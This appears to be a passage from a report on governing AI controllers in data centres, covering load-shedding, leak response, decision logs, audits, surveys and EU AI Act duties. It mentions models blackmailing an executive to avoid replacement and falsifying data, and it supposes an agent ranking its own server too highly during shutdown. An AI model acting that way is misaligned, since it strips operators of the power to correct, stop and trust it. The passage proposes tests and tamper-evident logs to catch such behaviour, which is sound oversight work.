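
### An order that would switch off the agent

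Suppose the grid operator orders a site to cut 8 MW, and the job scheduler is a language-model agent that chooses which racks to switch off. One of the lowest-priority racks contains the server that runs the agent. Keeping that server on would leave the site only about 10 kW short, roughly 0.1% of the order, which it could easily cut elsewhere. The question is who should decide whether to keep the server on.

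The agent shouldn't decide how much priority its own server gets when servers must be shut down. It can't finish its other tasks once it is off, so it has a reason to rank that server too highly, even if nobody has given it a goal of staying on. In Anthropic's tests, some models blackmailed an executive when they faced replacement, although that scenario was far more contrived than this one.

Keeping the agent running can also be legitimate, because something has to restart the postponed jobs gradually after the order ends, or the restart could breach a ramp limit. Staff should decide in advance whether the agent's server belongs in the protected class. If it doesn't, the agent should send its restart plan to a simple program on protected equipment, wait for confirmation and then let its own rack switch off. If the confirmation doesn't arrive in time to meet the order, the rack should still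 switch off and staff should take over the restart.

The envelope should forbid the agent to copy itself to another machine, change its server's priority or delay the order so that the agent can stay on. The separate monitor that checks the agent should keep running, because staff need to see whether the site has met the order.

Engineers can test whether an agent favours itself by giving it pairs of simulated orders that differ only in which rack the agent runs on. If it switches off a rack in 90 of 100 orders when it runs elsewhere, but in only 40 when it runs on that rack, it is favouring itself. Even an agent that passes shouldn't have the final decision, since a hard limit can enforce the shutdown sequence without relying on the agent's judgement.

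### Acting before anyone can approve

A coolant leak next to live electronics leaves less time for approval than most cooling faults. At two litres a minute, ten litres escape if a person takes five minutes to respond. An automatic valve that closes in five seconds limits the leak to less than a fifth of a litre, plus whatever remains in the pipes.

NVIDIA's leak-response software avoids this delay by following policies that engineers choose in advance. Rope-shaped sensors run above and around the racks, and pans inside the racks collect drips.

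A larger shutdown needs stronger evidence of a leak. Suppose shutting down one rack on a false alarm costs $5,000, while waiting for approval during a real leak causes $500,000 of extra damage. Automatic shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of a real leak is above about 1%, so one wet sensor may be enough. If shutting down the building costs $2 million and waiting causes $4 million of extra damage, the chance has to be above 33%. That shutdown should require several independent sensors to detect a leak, or a person's approval if there is time.

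Closing a valve stops the flow of coolant to the chips on that pipe, so the system has to cut their power before or as it closes the valve. Stopping jobs first would let them save their progress, but there may not be an extra minute for this in a serious leak. Engineers can choose the sequence for each size of leak and rehearse it on a test rack. The system then needs only fixed rules to carry it out.

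An AI system is more useful before an alarm than after one. It may notice that coolant pressure has been falling slowly for a week and ask staff to inspect a joint. It shouldn't be able to cancel a leak alarm, even if it thinks the sensor is faulty. After an automatic shutdown, a person should have to inspect the rack before power is restored, because the shutdown has removed the urgency and a dry sensor doesn't prove that the electronics are dry.

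## Records, audits and accountability

A technician can check a rack for water after an automatic shutdown, but needs a record of what the system measured, predicted and did to find out why the software cut the power. Operators can also use these records to review months of ordinary decisions and notice some risks before they cause an outage.

### Monitoring, logging, audit and investigation

Monitoring means watching the plant and the AI system while they run, so that someone can step in. Logging means recording what happened. An audit is a scheduled check of a period's records against a standard, even if nothing went wrong. An investigation starts from a particular event and works back to its causes.

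Doing one of these well doesn't make up for neglecting another. In the Dutch cooling failure described earlier, Google's logging was good enough to time events to the minute, but its monitoring alerted engineers late. A hall can also have excellent alarms but keep no record of the controller's forecasts, so staff may prevent an outage without learning why it nearly happened.

### What a decision record needs

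A good record lets an engineer who wasn't there work out what the system knew, what else it could have done and why it chose as it did. This invented entry covers one small change to a water setpoint:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and identity | 14:05:00, cooling controller, using its own account |
| Sensor readings | Supply water 20.4 °C, return water 26.3 °C, warmest cold aisle 24.6 °C |
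| Version | Model retrained at 02:00 that day, settings file 118 |
| Limits in force | Supply water 18–22 °C, return water below 29 °C, cold aisles below 27 °C |
| Alternatives rejected | Keep 20.4 °C (uses 4 kW more); 20.5 °C with one pump fewer (return water too warm) |
| Forecast for 14:20 | Warmest aisle 24.8 ± 0.2 °C, cooling power 408 kW |
| Action | Supply water to 20.5 °C; building management system accepted at 14:05:02 |
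| Outcome at 14:20 | Warmest aisle 25.3 °C, cooling power 409 kW, no other settings changed |
| Override | 14:22, shift engineer set 20.0 °C: "contractor has floor tiles up in row C" |

No limit was broken, but the aisle was 0.5 °C warmer than forecast, two and a half times the stated uncertainty. A change of 0.1 °C in the water can't explain a rise of 0.7 °C in the air. The open floor tiles in the engineer's note probably do, because they let cold air escape before it reaches the servers. Nobody would know that anything unusual had happened without the forecast, and an auditor who didn't have the note might blame the model.

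Recording the controller's version matters because a controller that retrains daily may choose differently tomorrow from the same readings. BCOOLER compares too many combinations of settings to list, so a readable log entry can include only the best few it rejected. If the software also stores the starting number for its random search, engineers can regenerate the rest. At 5 kB each, 288 entries a day take up about half a gigabyte a year, so storage is not an obstacle.

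A language-model agent needs a longer record, including the exact text it received, every command it ran and every result. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* recommends replaying such agents' work in an isolated environment and judging the evidence they leave behind as well as their answers. Because the same text can lead a language model to different actions, engineers have to repeat the replay and count how often each action occurs.

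### Keeping the records out of the system's reach

The AI system should be able to add to its records but not change or delete them. In the tests described earlier, some models falsified data to reach a target, and an agent that can edit a temperature log could do the same. It could also destroy evidence without meaning to deceive, for example by deleting old files when a disk fills up. The same restriction should apply to staff, who may have more reason than the software to hide a mistake.

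A hash chain is a common way to make changes to a log detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a piece of data, and any change to the data produces a different fingerprint. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so altering an entry breaks the chain from that point on. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the operator should send the latest hash to an outside party each day.

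A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the AI system wrote it, or that the AI system recorded everything it did. The building management system should therefore keep its own list of the commands it receives. If that list contains a command at 03:10 that is missing from the AI system's log, the log is incomplete.

### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

A language model can explain any action it takes, but it writes the explanation like its other text, by producing words that fit what came before, rather than by checking a record of its own calculations. The explanation may be accurate, or only plausible enough to convince people, as Anthropic found with the break-ins described earlier.

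Suppose an agent warms the supply water from 20 to 21 °C and writes that it did so because the night would be cool. Engineers can test this explanation with replays like those described earlier, 50 with the original forecast and 50 with a forecast of a warm night. If the agent raises the temperature in 45 runs with the cool forecast and 43 with the warm one, the forecast had little effect on the decision. Replays without the energy target would then show whether the target was the cause.

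An agent's explanations of its decisions are worth keeping because they suggest what to test, and sometimes the agent writes openly that it is ignoring a rule. But the explanations may be wrong, so an investigator should check them against other evidence. Replaying a decision requires the same version of the model, so an operator that rents the model should ask the supplier how long it will keep old versions available.

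### What an audit should measure

An auditor who only counts broken limits will learn little about a plant that rarely breaks any. These measures say more:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What should raise questions |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | Total site energy with and without AI control, for similar weather and computing load | Savings that vanish once chillers and server fans are included |
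| Near misses | Times the hall came within a set distance of harm, or a spare failed to start | More than in the previous year |
| Time close to limits | Hours within 1 °C of each temperature limit | Growth, especially on ordinary days |
| Forecast errors | Share of readings above the forecast plus its allowance | A share well above what the allowance implies |
| Loosened limits | Every change since a fixed date, with the approver and the evidence | Changes that all go in one direction |
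| Overrides | How often staff rejected or reversed a decision, and how often they were right | A sudden rise, or a fall to zero |

The fairest way to measure savings is to alternate days of AI control with days of ordinary control, as in the BCOOLER trials. For a system that saves $70,000 a year, a month of alternation costs the operator only about $2,900, because the savings are lost on half the days.

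Near misses are useful because they are much more common than outages. If a site has 20 one year and 40 the next, the increase is about 2.6 times the typical random variation, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A rise from no outages to one would show almost nothing. The operator has to define a near miss in advance, or staff under pressure will tend to define it narrowly.

TechTarget also recommends tracking how often staff override AI recommendations and how often changes fail. Staff may rarely override the AI because its recommendations are good or because they approve them out of habit. An auditor can tell which by reviewing a random sample of accepted recommendations.

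### Using up margin without breaking a rule

A controller can stay within every limit and still make a hall steadily less safe. Suppose the hall from the earlier illustration, which warms by 3 °C a minute without cooling and must stay below 35 °C, has a limit of 27 °C on its supply air. The controller starts at 24 °C and retrains every month. It avoids settings whose effects are uncertain, so at first it stays close to those it has already used. But each month of running slightly warmer adds data about warmer settings. Forecasts for those settings become more certain, so the next version raises the temperature by another quarter of a degree.

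| Month | Supply air | Time to 35 °C without cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 °C | 220 seconds |
| 4 | 25 °C | 200 seconds |
| 8 | 26 °C | 180 seconds |
| 12 | 27 °C | 160 seconds |

If cooling takes three minutes to return after a failure, the hall has no time to spare by month 8 and will overheat in any failure after that. A monthly review would miss this because each month's change is only 0.25 °C, which shortens the time before overheating by five seconds. Even a full year's log would show no breach of any limit.

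People can keep reducing the safety margin after the software reaches its limit. For example, a controller may run at its 27 °C limit for a year without a cooling failure. Someone then concludes from the lack of outages that the limit is too strict, and the operator raises it to 28 °C, which leaves only 140 seconds to respond if cooling fails.

The auditor should therefore compare current margins with those on a fixed date, and measure them in seconds as well as degrees. The operator can also set a minimum, such as 200 seconds, that only a named manager may lower. In this example, a 200-second minimum would stop the controller at 25 °C. A lower minimum may be enough if the operator's pumps and chillers restart within a minute.

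### What companies can trace and stop

Many companies that use AI agents couldn't supply the records for such an audit. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, surveyed 2,800 security executives and practitioners in ten countries about agents that help build and run software. Riley (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks report finds organizations struggle to track and secure AI*, reports that two in five organisations said they were unable to reconstruct what an agent had done. Pogorelec (2026), in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions*, writes that they "have been unable" to do so, which could mean it happened only once.

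One easily fixed cause is that agents' actions appear in the logs under an engineer's identity, which 53% of respondents in the same survey reported. An investigator then has to work out which actions were the engineer's before looking for the cause of a fault. A cooling agent should have its own account from the first day.

Stopping an agent can also be slow. Riley reports that 60% of organisations need manual work to revoke software accounts' access, and that replacing compromised credentials takes 2.5 days on average. At a data centre, the switch back to the fallback controller must not depend on either process. Riley also reports that 97% of organisations were at least somewhat confident that they could secure their AI, although only 36% could monitor its behaviour in live use.

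Other surveys found similar results. Salt Security, another security vendor, found that 17.5% of respondents could interrupt agents automatically and 12.5% could fully track their actions, according to Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* (2026). Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, surveyed 919 executives and practitioners. OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can’t stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* reports that 82% of the executives thought their policies protected them from unauthorised actions, while only 21% had a live view of what their agents were doing. Pogorelec's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) describes a survey closer to data centre work, in which 62% of IT professionals used agents to diagnose outages and 56% couldn't measure the quality of the agents' output.

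Palo Alto Networks, Salt Security and Gravitee all sell products to fix the problems their surveys report, so they gain if the figures look alarming. They also asked different questions, which is why the results vary so widely. None of the surveys covers cooling plants, and their figures are more relevant to the language-model agents that data centres have begun to install than to learned cooling controllers. A controller that outputs twelve numbers every five minutes is far easier to log than an agent that writes and runs commands.

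### When the EU AI Act applies

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, including safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which can include data centres. In July 2026, the EU narrowed its definition of a safety component. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a safety component is meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or would endanger them if it failed. Software used solely for purposes such as optimising performance doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

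It is unclear whether a cooling controller counts as high-risk, because none of the draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* covers cooling. The examples treat AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, and AI that optimises a network or manages repair requests as not high-risk.

A supplier can argue that its controller exists to save energy, but a bad setting can overheat a hall, destroy equipment and perhaps cut off a hospital's records. The exception for dangerous failures refers to health and safety but not property, so it may not apply if the only harm is ruined servers.

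Independent safeguards probably affect whether a controller counts as high-risk. The Commission's draft excludes a maintenance tool for gas pipelines from that category partly because the existing safety systems work without it. By the same reasoning, a controller backed by separate thermostats and a working fallback is less likely to be high-risk than one whose mistakes nothing else would catch. This gives suppliers a useful incentive to keep the safeguards separate.

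McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the draft guidelines, explains that the category applies only where a government has designated the operator a "critical entity". The same software could therefore be high-risk at one data centre and not at another. The Commission plans to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

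### Dates and duties under the Act

For high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, the main duties apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than the EU first planned:

| Duty | What it involves | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | The system records events automatically; supplier and operator keep the logs they control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight | People can understand, override and stop the system, and the operator assigns trained staff to do so | 2 December 2027 |
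| Incident reporting | The supplier reports serious incidents to national authorities and investigates them | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably 2 December 2027 in practice |

The reporting duty has two dates because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027. For AI in certain regulated products, the logging and oversight duties start later, on 2 August 2028. Systems already in use on the starting date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is uncertain whether a controller that retrains every day would keep its exemption.

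Suppliers also lack most of the technical standards that would show them how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

Six months of logs would be too short to reveal the erosion in the example above. At month 12, the oldest entry would come from month 6, so half of the loss would be missing. Operators should keep summaries of temperatures, limits and recovery times for as long as the system runs.

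The reporting duty is also narrow. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, a supplier normally has 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if someone may have died, and two if critical infrastructure has been seriously and irreversibly disrupted. The definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes and criticises as vague, also covers serious harm to health, property or the environment. A temporary outage like CME's is hard to call irreversible, so if a high-risk AI system caused a similar one without hurting anyone or badly damaging anything, the supplier might not have to report it.

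### The United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. The advice from CISA and its partners on AI in industrial control is voluntary. The closest thing to a logging duty is in the proposed grid standards, which would require large sites to record electrical faults.

Duties under European law depend mainly on what the software is for, so a supplier may avoid them by selling a controller as an energy saver. The American grid proposals instead cover how the whole site behaves, whatever software it runs. They would capture a sudden loss of 50 MW, but not a hall that gets a little warmer every month.

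### Operator, supplier and tenant

Suppose a hall overheats the night after a software update, causing an outage. The supplier's new model underestimates heat from dense racks, a tenant has installed such racks without telling anyone, and the operator has left a spare pump broken for a month. The supplier, the tenant and the operator could each have prevented the outage.

The operator should answer to customers for the results of the AI system's decisions, because only the operator can see the whole plant. It sets the operating limits, maintains the fallback and decides how many people are on shift. Blaming the AI system or its vendor doesn't remove these duties.

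The supplier knows things the operator can't easily find out, such as the conditions in the training data and faults at other sites. It should disclose known weaknesses, announce every update before installing it and help with investigations. The tenant should report changes in its equipment and register services that people's safety depends on. It should also have the right to see the temperature records for its own racks, since it can't otherwise tell whether the operator is reducing the racks' safety margin.

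Under the EU AI Act, a company that provides a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts must agree in writing on the information and technical access they will share. The Act covers suppliers that sell in the EU wherever they are based, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

An operator can also take on a supplier's legal duties. If it makes an energy-saving controller high-risk by giving it the job of protecting the hall from fire, the law treats the operator as the provider. The original supplier must then hand over documentation and describe known failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use. Operators should check for that exclusion before they widen a system's role.

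### Outside audits

An operator that audits itself has a reason to be lenient, because it keeps the savings while customers and the public bear much of the loss from an outage. Voluntary disclosure varies. Google gave a detailed account of its Dutch failure, but Amazon left the cooling shortfall at its Virginia site unexplained. The AI Act also lets suppliers assess their own compliance, even for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure.

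Operators object that an auditor would see confidential information. A plant's layout could help an attacker, job records could reveal a tenant's business, and the supplier wants to protect its model. Most of these risks are manageable. The measures in the audit table require temperatures, limits and overrides but no customer data, and the auditor can work on site without taking copies. Engineers can replay decisions without revealing the model's internals. But some secrecy does weaken the audit, because an auditor who can't see the training data may not know whether it included a heatwave.

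Cost is a stronger objection to audits at small sites. A $40,000 annual audit would use up more than half of the $70,000 a year that a 0.1 MW saving is worth. At the 10 MW site described at the start, where software saved 1.2 MW, it would use up less than 5% of about $840,000. If an outage would cost everyone affected a total of $50 million, the audit is worthwhile once it lowers the yearly chance of one by 0.08 percentage points. Small operators that use the same software could share the cost of testing it and pay separately only for a short check of their own plant.

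An audit can also become a formality, particularly if the operator chooses and pays the auditor. Tenants or an insurer could choose the auditor instead. The auditor should randomly select which days to examine and test the equipment as well as check the records, for instance by asking staff to start the spare pump and return the hall to its fallback controller while the auditor watches.
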